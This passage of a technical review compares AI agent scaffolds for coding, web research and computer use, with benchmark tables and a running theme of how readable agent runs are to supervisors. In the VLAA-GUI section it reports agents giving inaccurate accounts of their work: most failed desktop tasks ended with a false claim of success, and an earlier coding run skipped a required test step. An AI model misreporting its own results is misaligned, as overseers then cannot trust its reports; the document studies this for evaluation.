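A few recent systems bring back fixed stages and let a model work in a loop inside each one. Of these, iCAT-agent has the best results. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests it against ordinary loops. iCAT-agent first checks whether the bug report includes the faulty file and function, a description of a fix, and steps to reproduce the bug. If any of these is missing, an Explorer agent searches the code for the likely cause. A Validator then writes a test while a Patch Editor writes a fix.

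The Validator must produce a test that fails on the unrepaired code, the step that GPT-4 Turbo skipped in the Requests run. The Patch Editor receives the test results but not the tests, so it can't tailor a fix to them. The Validator never receives the Patch Editor's reasoning. Once they start work, the two exchange only three kinds of message: a candidate patch, a test result and an acceptance. These messages form a short, readable record of the run. Unlike Agentless, iCAT-agent can keep revising a patch that fails.

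| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary loop | iCAT-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 62.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 67.4% |

The loop is SWE-agent in the Claude row and mini-SWE-agent in the others. On SWE-bench Pro, Chen and colleagues took the loops' scores from the public leaderboard, so other people ran them, possibly under different conditions. A closer comparison is with a coordinator-led team of agents that Chen and colleagues built on Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, the team solved 61.1% of issues at $2.67 per issue, against $1.49 for iCAT-agent. iCAT-agent solved 82 issues that the team did not, while the team solved 36 that iCAT-agent did not. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.

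So the lead over that rival is probably real on those tasks, but many of the tasks were flawed. Chen and colleagues used all 731 tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro, and Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded 480 of them. In 141 cases, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. Running both iCAT-agent and a plain loop on the repaired set, without network access, would show how much of the lead remains.

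*Kozuchi Agent*, by Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026), goes further towards a pipeline by wrapping mini-SWE-agent in eight phases, including reproducing the issue, finding the code, fixing it and verifying the patch. Fifteen permitted transitions connect the phases, and some lead back to an earlier phase after a failure. Using Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight model with no extra training, the agent solved between 334 and 343 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues in single runs. When it used eight runs and applied each run's tests to the other runs' patches, it solved 374 (74.8%).

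Bahrami and colleagues say they did not test the phases' contribution by removing them. Vals AI's list offers only a rough check. On that list, Qwen 3.6 27B, which is slightly newer than the model Kozuchi used, scored 70.0% in bare mini-SWE-agent, compared with 67% to 69% for Kozuchi's single runs. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 86.0%, well above what Kozuchi reached with eight runs and a selection step. The phases may still have helped the older model, but switching to Qwen 3.8 27B would have helped more.

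A fixed pipeline made the agent easier to inspect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that later agents surpassed the fixed pipeline, but values the handovers between its stages as places to catch mistakes. For example, before the model reads any function, ordinary code can check whether the chosen files fit with what the project's other files import. This check adds little overhead and works the same way whichever model is used. The paper recommends measuring a fixed pipeline first, then asking which of the remaining failures more autonomy would fix.

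## Evidence from research and search benchmarks

Most of the coding comparisons change only the scaffold or only the model's training, so they can't show which adds more. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (September 2026) changed both on web-research questions while keeping the search tools the same. Their DAGent system splits a question into a human-readable graph of smaller searches. They tested it with and without training against agent loops that used the same model.

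### A task graph that grows

A directed acyclic graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. In DAGent, each node is a sub-task, and an arrow means that one sub-task needs another's result. The model plays two roles. As the Orchestrator, it plans the graph. As an Executor, it carries out one sub-task in its own ReAct loop, with tools for searching and reading pages. The graph starts empty and grows in rounds:

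1. The Orchestrator adds a small batch of sub-tasks. Each has written instructions and a list of the earlier sub-tasks whose results it needs.
2. Executors work on the batch in parallel. Each then writes a short report with five fields: the answer, a brief explanation, the main steps taken, a confidence between 0 and 1, and any remaining uncertainties.
3. The Orchestrator reads the reports and marks each sub-task as a success, uncertain or not found. Unless it was a success, the sub-task gets another attempt with a different search strategy, up to three attempts in all.
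4. The Orchestrator plans the next batch in the light of the reports. Once it has enough evidence, it schedules a single answer step, which ends the run.

One test question asks for a person who studied in Africa, Britain and the United States and became a dean at the African university they had attended. This person also built a venue to show their own and other people's work, and the venue turned 25 between 2015 and 2020. Under DAGent's planning rules, the Orchestrator would first turn indirect clues into plain facts, such as that the venue opened between 1990 and 1995. It would then look for candidates by running several searches at once, each combining two or three clues, and check each candidate against one clue at a time.

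An Executor sees only its own instructions and the reports it depends on, not the original question. If a report leaves out something the Executor needs, the Executor can use a recall tool to search the full log behind that report. This reduces the information loss that limits ordinary pipelines. With Qwen3-32B, Executors used the tool in 22% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks and less often on the other two benchmarks.

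The same model averaged about 68 tool calls per BrowseComp-Plus question, but the graph had only about 12 nodes. A supervisor could follow the run by reading about a dozen short reports and open a full log only where something looked wrong. DAGent also never deletes or rewires a node, so the finished graph records which reports each Executor received.

### Sharing out the reward

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in both roles with a version of GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. Ordinary outcome training gives every step in a run the same reward. The graph makes it possible to be more selective, because it records which searches fed the final answer, directly or through other nodes, and which led nowhere. The rewards are

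$$
\tilde r =
\begin{cases}
R & \text{for a sub-task that fed the answer,}\\
0.5\,R & \text{for a sub-task that did not,}\\
R - 0.3\,\min(N,5) & \text{for the Orchestrator.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $N$ is the number of planning turns that broke the rules, for instance by leaving a report unmarked or scheduling the answer alongside other searches.

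If a run with eight searches ends in the right answer and six of the searches contributed to it, each of those six receives a reward of 1 and each of the other two receives 0.5. If the Orchestrator broke the rules in two turns of that run, its reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The program then compares Orchestrators only with Orchestrators and Executors only with Executors across eight attempts at the same question, because the rewards of the many Executors would otherwise outweigh the signal about planning.

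Use in the answer is only a rough sign that a report or search helped. An answer can use a misleading report and still be right, and a search that rules out a false lead may help without being used. When Liu and colleagues gave unused searches no reward, the agent did worse than with ordinary outcome training. Of the five values they tried, giving unused searches half the reward worked best.

This method doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps. The reward still comes from the final answer, but the readable record determines how it is divided among the steps. The penalty also encourages the model to keep its plans in the form that people designed, whereas ordinary outcome training doesn't reward or penalize form.

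### Structure and training in a small model

BrowseComp-Plus asks questions from BrowseComp but has the agent search a fixed collection of documents. Liu and colleagues tested 150 of its questions, along with the 103 GAIA questions that need only text and the 100 Chinese-language questions of xbench-DeepSearch. They trained only on 680 other BrowseComp-Plus questions. These are the percentages of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, where the loop has a context window of 109,000 tokens:

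| | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, untrained | 28.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Loop, outcome training | 34.7 | 36.9 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| Graph, untrained | 40.0 | 46.6 | 60.0 | 48.9 |
| Graph, outcome training | 46.0 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Graph, structure-aware training | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 56.2 |

Outcome training raised the loop's average by 4.5 points and the graph's by 4.4, while switching the untrained model from the loop to the graph raised its average by 13.5. The untrained graph beat the trained loop on all three benchmarks, by 5.3, 9.7 and 12.0 points. Sharing the reward according to the graph added another 3.0 points on average and beat ordinary outcome training in each of three training runs.

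In this experiment, training helped about as much whether the model worked in a loop or a graph, so a developer who wants readable structure could have it and still train the model. The result is also evidence against the idea that structure only makes up for missing training, since the trained model gained as much from the graph as the untrained one did.

The comparison favors the graph more than the table suggests, because the loop had to fit its work into one context window while the graph gave every sub-task a fresh window of about 40,000 tokens. A fairer comparison is with a loop that summarizes finished work and can use up to ten such windows. After outcome training, this loop scored 41.3 on BrowseComp-Plus, 38.8 on GAIA and 56.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. The untrained graph scored 1.3 points lower on BrowseComp-Plus, but 7.8 points higher on GAIA and 4.0 points higher on xbench-DeepSearch.

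The training was also light: 21 updates on 32 questions each, or about one pass through the training set. It adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Kimi-Researcher's gain of 18 points on a different test suggests that heavier training can produce much larger gains.

Liu and colleagues also designed the winning system, and its instructions suit these benchmarks. The Orchestrator is told in its prompt that every question has an answer and that it must not reply that there is too little information. This is bad advice for much real research, where the available information may not answer the question.

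### Larger models

The untrained graph also beat the untrained 109,000-token loop with larger Qwen3 models. Its lead, in percentage points, was:

| Model size | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 12.0 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| 32 billion | 16.0 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| 235 billion | 9.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The graph's average lead over the loop nearly halves between the smallest model and the largest. But the loop fails less often with a larger model, which leaves fewer failures for the graph to fix. The graph had 21% fewer failures than the loop with the smallest model, 23% fewer with the middle one and 18% fewer with the largest. This decline is much gentler, and the tests are too small to establish that it is real. For example, the 5.8-point lead on GAIA amounts to six questions in a single run.

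A bigger doubt is that Liu and colleagues turned off reasoning for every system, although Qwen3 models can reason at length before they act. With reasoning on, a model might plan well enough inside a plain loop that the explicit graph would add less.

With GPT-5, a much stronger model than Qwen3, and a window of 327,000 tokens, DAGent led the best published rival by 5.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 2.5 on GAIA and 2.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. The rivals on BrowseComp-Plus were large models in ReAct loops, including GPT-5, while those on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch were complete agent systems, some built on different models. The rivals' scores came from earlier papers, so this is weaker evidence than the Qwen3 results, but it gives some reason to think that DAGent's advantage isn't confined to weak models.

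### Fixed plans and growing plans

The most useful result for the wider question comes from versions of DAGent that had to plan earlier. All of these scores are for Qwen3-32B without further training:

| | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 31.3 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Graph fixed before the search starts | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| Graph planned first, then patched | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
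| Graph that grows with the evidence | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 |

A graph fixed in advance did about as well as a plain loop. Nearly all of the benefit came from being able to change the plan, which supports Tobin's complaint about fixed graphs of operations. Even the fixed graph was more flexible than an ordinary pipeline, since the model drew a new graph for each question. On BrowseComp-Plus, planning the graph first and patching it later used 40% more tokens than growing it gradually, because the agent worked on branches it turned out not to need.

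Some of the features that make DAGent readable also made it more accurate. Removing the short reports lowered its score by 5.0 to 8.0 points, depending on the benchmark. Removing the rule that each Executor receives only the reports it depends on lowered the score by 8.0 to 12.6 points.

That rule is a form of decomposition that hides context, an approach Christiano was more hopeful about than Habryka. It now seems to help with research questions that contain several clues, at least for mid-sized models that aren't allowed to think at length. However, such questions may be unusually easy to split up.

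### Search agents trained as single models

Other groups have focused on training and kept the scaffold simple. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents ASearcher, a single 32-billion-parameter model that learned to search by reinforcement learning, with up to 128 actions per attempt. It scored 58.1 on GAIA and 51.1 on xbench-DeepSearch with basic search tools. DAGent's untrained graph, on a different model of about the same size, scored 55.3 and 65.0.

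Gao and colleagues then added scaffolding without retraining the model. They gave it a summary tool run by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, and combined the answers of 16 parallel attempts. The score rose by 13.7 points to 71.8 on one benchmark and by 23.9 points to 75.0 on the other, ahead of both OpenAI's Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher. So scaffolding improved the results even in a project built around training, though it used many times the computation.

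Salesforce's *SFR-DeepResearch* keeps the tools basic during training because the researchers worried that more helpful ones would make the tasks too easy to learn from. Its page reader removes all links, so the model can find new pages only by searching. The best agent, built on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, close to the scores reported for Kimi-Researcher and Deep Research on the exam.

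Its training handles credit more bluntly than DAGent's. Every step in a run of $T$ steps gets the same advantage,

$$A = \frac{r-\mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}\times T},$$

so a step in a 40-step run counts a quarter as much as one in a 10-step run with the same result. This stops long runs from dominating the training, but it doesn't separate useful searches from useless ones. The researchers expect single agents to cope better with unfamiliar tasks, because no preset workflow constrains them. They also accept that multi-agent systems can perform better and more efficiently within the workflows they were designed for.

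The closest challenge to DAGent's results comes from a newer agent. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B family to imitate about 55,000 successful search runs by a larger model. The agent is still a trained model in a single loop, although it learned by imitation rather than end-to-end training. Liu and colleagues tested their untrained graph on a model from the same family.

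| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained loop, run by Li, Jiang and colleagues | 20.8 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Untrained loop, run by Liu and colleagues | 33.3 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Untrained graph | 50.0 | 57.3 | 59.0 |
| Trained loop | 54.8 | 64.1 | 65.0 |

Here the trained loop beats the untrained graph by 4.8 to 6.8 points, the reverse of the result with Qwen3-8B. The training was far more extensive than DAGent's, though it took only about eight hours on eight graphics processors. It seems likely that enough training can outweigh the benefit of a good graph, and that the graph did better with Qwen3-8B partly because that model received so little training.

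The two groups' tests don't match well enough to settle the question. Their scores for an untrained loop differ by 12.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and, in the opposite direction, by 9.7 points on GAIA. These differences are larger than the trained loop's lead over the graph. Published scores for ASearcher also vary. Li, Jiang and colleagues list it at 52.8 on GAIA and 42.0 on xbench-DeepSearch, well below Gao and colleagues' figures. Testing whether the trained Nemotron model still gains from being put into the graph would be more informative.

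### Frontier models alone and in teams

Developers of frontier models now publish scores for both single agents and teams of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two kinds of team. In the first, five or ten copies of the model, including one lead, receive the whole question, have the same tools and send each other messages. In the second, a lead agent can create any number of helpers, and each helper receives only the instructions the lead writes for it.

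On BrowseComp, the ten-agent team scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Anthropic estimates that it was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. A five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast, so the next five agents saved little time. Costs rose with the number of agents. Anthropic collected these scores on a pre-release version of Opus 5 and advises using them only to compare set-ups. Opus 5 scored 90.8% in the published single-agent test, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results.

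*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report, describes an "Agent Swarm" in which an orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents stay frozen. If both were learning at once, it would be hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad division of the work or a bad search. InfoQ (2026) reports that the orchestrator also tends to fall back on using a single agent, a problem Moonshot AI calls "serial collapse". The reward therefore encourages creating sub-agents as well as completing sub-tasks.

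This table gives each model's BrowseComp scores alone and in a team. The K2.5 scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card, and the K2.6 scores come from the AI Agent Knowledge Base, a wiki. R&D World took the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scores from an Anthropic system card.

| Model | One agent | Several agents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 3.1 |
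| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (pre-release) | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 |

The gain from using a team instead of a single agent stays between three and just over five points, while single-agent scores rise by more than 15 points across the models. Teams therefore fixed a larger share of the single agent's failures with stronger models, from about a seventh for K2.5 to a third for Opus 5. Some of the gain must come from extra spending, and a single agent given the same budget might close part of the gap.

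Context management, a simpler kind of scaffolding that helps the model manage its history, improved K2.5's score more than the swarm did. The model scored 60.6% when it worked alone without this help. Context management added 14.3 points, and the swarm added another 3.5. The swarm helped more on WideSearch, where it raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0. WideSearch asks an agent to collect many separate pieces of information, a task that is easy to divide among agents.

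Adding agents doesn't guarantee a sensible division of labour. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested how well models direct teams of sub-agents. K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. One possible reason is that K2.5's training rewarded it for creating sub-agents, whether or not the task needed so many.

### Who divides the work

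Agentless puts every bug through the same stages, which people chose in advance. None of the successful systems here works that way. DAGent comes closest, because people wrote its planning rules, including the advice to find candidates before checking them, and ordinary code rejects plans that break certain rules. But the model decides what the sub-tasks are and when to stop.

Anthropic's engineers chose the number of agents in the peer teams and gave them a way to send messages, then left the agents to divide the work. In the set-up with helpers, the lead agent also decides how many helpers to create. Moonshot AI leaves the most to its agents, since its orchestrator learned through reinforcement learning how to divide tasks. In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the company stresses that the swarm has no "predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows".

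The frontier scores therefore support scaffolds with several agents, but they don't show that a human-designed sequence of steps can stay competitive. They also give little evidence of how a model without agent training would do in such a team, because these teams are built from agents that already search very well on their own.

When the model divides the work, some systems remain easier to read than others. The sub-tasks in DAGent and the instructions to Anthropic's helpers are written in ordinary language, so a supervisor can check what each agent was asked to do, but the amount of reading differs enormously. A DAGent run on BrowseComp-Plus produces about a dozen reports, while Moonshot AI, on its *Agent Swarm* page, advertises up to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls for a single task.

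## Evidence from web navigation and computer use

Coding and search agents work mostly with text, so one part of a scaffold can pass its work to another in words without losing much. An agent that operates a desktop or a website usually receives a screenshot. It has to find the right control, click within a few pixels of it and notice when the click did nothing.

Modular agents often divide this work between a planner, which decides what to do, and a grounding model, which finds where on the screen to do it. The planner might write "click the Save button", and the grounding model returns coordinates. If the screen shows two Save buttons, the grounding model must choose between them using only that sentence. A native agent avoids this handover because a single model turns screenshots into mouse and keyboard actions. *OmegaUse* (2026), which presents a native agent, adds that modular designs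 accumulate errors across their parts and often need a lot of hand engineering.

Screenshots lose information in both designs, however. As Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, point out, a spreadsheet total looks the same whether the cell holds a formula or a typed number. Let $s$ be the state of the computer's files and programs, and $f(s)$ the screenshot it produces. If

$$f(s_1) = f(s_2)$$

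but the task is complete only in $s_1$, no agent can tell from that screenshot whether it has finished, however good its vision. It can click on the cell to reveal the formula, or read the file with a line of code. Code is usually quicker and more exact, but any agent could have access to it, modular or not.

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) presents the company's modular agent, Sai. On a vaccine-booking task, GPT-5.6 Sol read the patient's name, Jeniffer, from a document on the screen and typed "Jennifer" four times. Sai extracted the documents' text with code and stored the name as a variable, which preserved the spelling.

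### Agent S, a modular agent

Simular's earlier agents are the best-documented modular agents. Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent S2, in which a manager split the task into subgoals and a worker chose actions to reach them. According to Steel.dev, Claude 3.7 Sonnet filled both roles, while UI-TARS-72B-DPO found the screen coordinates. UI-TARS is a native agent, so this modular system already depended on a model trained to operate computers.

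Its successor, Agent S3, drops the manager. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, describe how it works with a selection method called Behavior Judge:

1. The worker looks at the instruction, the screen and the history of the run. It then chooses a mouse or keyboard action, or calls a coding agent.
2. The coding agent writes and runs code, then returns a summary and a checklist so that the worker can verify the result on the screen.
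3. The scaffold repeats the whole task several times from the same starting state.
4. For each action in each run, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks, the scaffold marks the pointer's position and enlarges the area around it.
5. A judge reads these accounts side by side, with the first and last screenshots of each run, and picks one run.

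Removing the manager from Agent S2 raised its OSWorld score with GPT-5 from 48.8% to 57.9% and cut the time per task from 39 minutes to 19. The coding agent and other changes in Agent S3 brought the score to 62.6% and the time to 15 minutes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that current models can keep track of a short plan without a manager, and that a manager's subgoals can become outdated as the screen changes. This is a problem for transparent design, because a written list of subgoals is one of the first things a supervisor would want to read.

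Selecting among ten runs raised the score from 62.6% to 69.9%, a gain equal to about a tenth of the final figure. With the weaker GPT-5 Mini, selection added 10.4 points. The benefit depends on the judge. When an existing judge scored each GPT-5 Mini run separately instead of comparing them, the score rose only from 49.8% with one run to 50.4% with ten.

On 159 tasks with at least one good and one bad run, the judge's choice passed the benchmark's check 78.4% of the time. After inspecting the apparent mistakes by hand, the researchers put its accuracy at 92.8%, because the benchmark's scripts sometimes reject valid solutions. The judge could miss small details, such as a minus sign. It also tended to prefer runs with many visible clicks to runs in which code did everything in one step.

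A single run cost $0.72, so ten cost over $7, not counting the comparison. *Agent Alpha* (2026) also criticises such methods because information gained in one run isn't available to the others. Repeated runs are hard to use outside a test, since ten attempts at a task that requires one email may send ten.

### Native agents

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025 as part of Operator, combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Native agents like this run in an ordinary agent loop, in which each action returns a new screenshot.

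ByteDance's *UI-TARS* (2025) likewise puts perception, reasoning, memory and action into one model, which its developers refined using records of its own runs. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor trained with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Its developers also merged agents specialised in different areas by interpolating their weights. The resulting model scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so it could do software engineering as well as operate screens.

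Most leading native agents are now general models, such as Claude, that can also use a computer. Specialised models can still do well. H Company's Holo3, which has only 35 billion parameters, scored 80.4% on OSWorld in April 2026.

### OSWorld scores since 2024

When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *OSWorld*, the best model completed 12.24% of its 369 tasks and people completed 72.36%. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. The first row below, from Steel.dev, therefore isn't strictly comparable with the others. Those come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's list, and give the best score of each kind up to that date.

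| Date | Native agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, 32.6% | Agent S2, 34.5% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten, 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, best of ten, 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
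| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

The list leaves out some results that developers reported themselves. For example, TheAGI Company reported a score of 76.26% in October 2025 for its OSAgent, trained with reinforcement learning, which would have put a native agent ahead at the time.

The modular agents in the last four rows could run code, while the native ones worked only through the screen, so the 4.2-point lead in August can't be credited to modular structure alone. Picking the best of several attempts doesn't explain the lead, because Intelligence-Indeed Agent made only one attempt per task.

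High OSWorld scores can also be poor predictors of performance on other desktop tasks, especially for small native models. On a newer set of tasks, *OpenComputer* (2026) found that EvoCUA-8B fell from 46.1% to 10.9%, and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B from 52.3% to 5.7%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI put at 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, scored 68.3% on the newer tasks, so greater difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the smaller models' drops.

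OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. An agent gets a partial score for the checkpoints it passes and a stricter score for the tasks it completes in full. Steel.dev lists these recent results:

| Agent | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Sai, modular | 73.0% | 28.25% |
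| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | not given |

The ranking is approximate because Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI tested Astra on a subset. The clearest difference is in cost. Simular reports that Sai costs $15.70 per task and Opus 5 costs $23.70, and attributes the saving partly to code that carries out several actions per model call. On version 2.1 of the benchmark, in October 2026, Sai's partial score was 77.3% and Opus 5's was 77.67%, so Sai no longer led in accuracy. Simular helped create the benchmark and ran its own agent's tests.

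### Websites

On WebArena's replica websites, people complete 78.24% of the tasks. Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena Human* lists an agent called cotomi Act at 76.5% in May 2026, or 80.4% with extra computation at run time. An older system on the same list, SteP, scored 40.8%. The list compares whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of splitting an agent into modules.

Extra computation soon stops helping if it is used only to collect more votes on the next action. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had a model propose several actions at each step and carried out the most popular one. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, ten proposals per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, but twenty did slightly worse than ten and used twice as many tokens.

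Live websites were much harder for agents than published results had suggested. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. Agents with high published scores on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, did far worse, and many were no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The exceptions were OpenAI's Operator and Claude 3.7 with computer use, which both use models their developers had trained for this work.

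The top scores have since risen close to the maximum. In a ranking reproduced by Careerflow, also judged by people, Hark's Handoff scores 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 scores 97.3%, while ACT-2, an Enhans agent that uses GPT-5.4, scores 57.3%. Scores depend heavily on the judge, though. Steel.dev reports that an earlier Navigator got 78.7% from people and 64.7% from an automatic judge.

The scaffold can change an agent's cost on web tasks much more than its accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two scaffolds. The model scored 40.0% in Browser-Use and 36.7% in SeeAct, but the Browser-Use run cost $1,577 and the SeeAct run cost $246.

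### The same model alone and in a modular scaffold

A few models have been tested both alone in a thin loop and inside a modular scaffold. In several of the pairs below, the two scores come from different testers. The OSWorld 2.0 row counts tasks completed in full.

| Model | Benchmark | Alone | In a modular scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OSWorld-Verified | 23.0% | Agent S2.5, 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 66.3% | Agent S3, one run, 66.0%; VLAA-GUI, 74.9% |
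| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 72.1% | VLAA-GUI, 71.7%; Pointer, 81.5% |
| SFR-CUA, a 31-billion-parameter Salesforce model | OSWorld-Verified | 66.9% | StateAct, 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 80.9% | StateAct, 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | StateAct, 26.9% |

The modular scaffold more than doubled o3's score, probably because o3 was poor at locating controls and Agent S2.5 used another model for that. The gains for Claude are smaller and depend partly on which thin loop is the baseline. After Anthropic fixed its zoom tool and changed a token limit, Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, which is higher than Opus 4.8's score in StateAct.

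StateAct provides the closest comparison on long tasks. Its main agent works through code and has no mouse or keyboard. It hands purely visual jobs to a specialist agent that uses the screen, which it needed on only 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Before a run ends, a separate checker inspects the saved files without seeing the main agent's report of its work. In one run, the checker found that only 8 of 14 events were in the calendar.

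StateAct raised Opus 4.8's partial score to 61.6%, from 54.8% with a screenshot loop. It also cut the cost per task from about $72 to $7.80, although it used more model calls (155 against 103). Some of the saving probably came from different thinking settings, since the screenshot loop ran at the maximum while StateAct let the model adjust how much it thought.

StateAct needed both code and screen access. With code alone, its partial score was 45.9%. When Yang, Jian and colleagues blocked the screen specialist and gave the main agent the mouse and keyboard instead, the score was 51.3%, below that of the ordinary screenshot loop. They attribute StateAct's gains to reading files directly, not to adding more layers of agents, but the 51.3% result suggests that keeping screen work separate also helps.

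The effect of extra modules is easier to see in *VLAA-GUI*, where Han, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold of the same name. Using Sonnet 4.6, they started with a version that already had a grounding model and a coding agent, then added a completion checker, a module that breaks repetitive loops and a search tool. The score rose from 69.19% to 71.67%, or about nine more tasks out of 361.

In one task, the agent had to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. The checker rejected its first claim to have finished because the numbers were still grey, and its second because the file was unsaved. Such checks also help supervisors by producing written reasons for accepting or rejecting a result. But even with the checker, 91.9% of the tasks Sonnet 4.6 failed ended with a false claim of success. StateAct's checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it didn't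 detect wrong values.

For recent Claude models on short desktop tasks, the best modular scaffolds and Anthropic's own loop score within a few points of each other. In the one close comparison on long tasks, the modular scaffold was more accurate and cost less. This doesn't show how much the modules contributed, because none of these comparisons tested the same model in a plain loop with equal access to code and the screen.

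## Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. A modular scaffold more than doubled o3's score on desktop tasks, but on short tasks the best ones raise recent Claude models' scores by only a few points over Anthropic's own loop. DAGent's lead over a plain loop fell from 13.5 points to 7.7 as the underlying model grew, and METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and the developers' products. If so, the capability gap should be temporary, since choosing a readable scaffold would sacrifice little performance.

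But whether scaffolds matter and whether readable agents keep up are separate questions. Let $a(m,s)$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. The spread between scaffolds is

$$S(m) = \max_s a(m,s) - \min_s a(m,s).$$

The capability gap, by contrast, compares the best readable agent with the best trained one, even if they use different models.

When the spread between scaffolds is large, the readable ones could be at the top or the bottom. A spread near zero is more informative, because if the test included a pipeline, it must have done about as well as a loop with the same model. The best trained agent could still be ahead if it uses a model that pipeline builders can't get.

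### Costs that differ a hundredfold

Gundlach and colleagues made the broadest estimate of the spread, using 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. They took their data from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which publishes accuracy and cost and usually runs each model in a specialist scaffold and a generalist one. In the generalist scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code.

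Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In the strongest cases, switching from the generalist to a specialist scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about a hundredfold. To put this in perspective, Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the fall in the price of AI at fixed performance, which they put at about tenfold a year. If prices fall by a factor $d$ each year, a saving by a factor $g$ is worth

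$$\frac{\log g}{\log d}\ \text{years},$$

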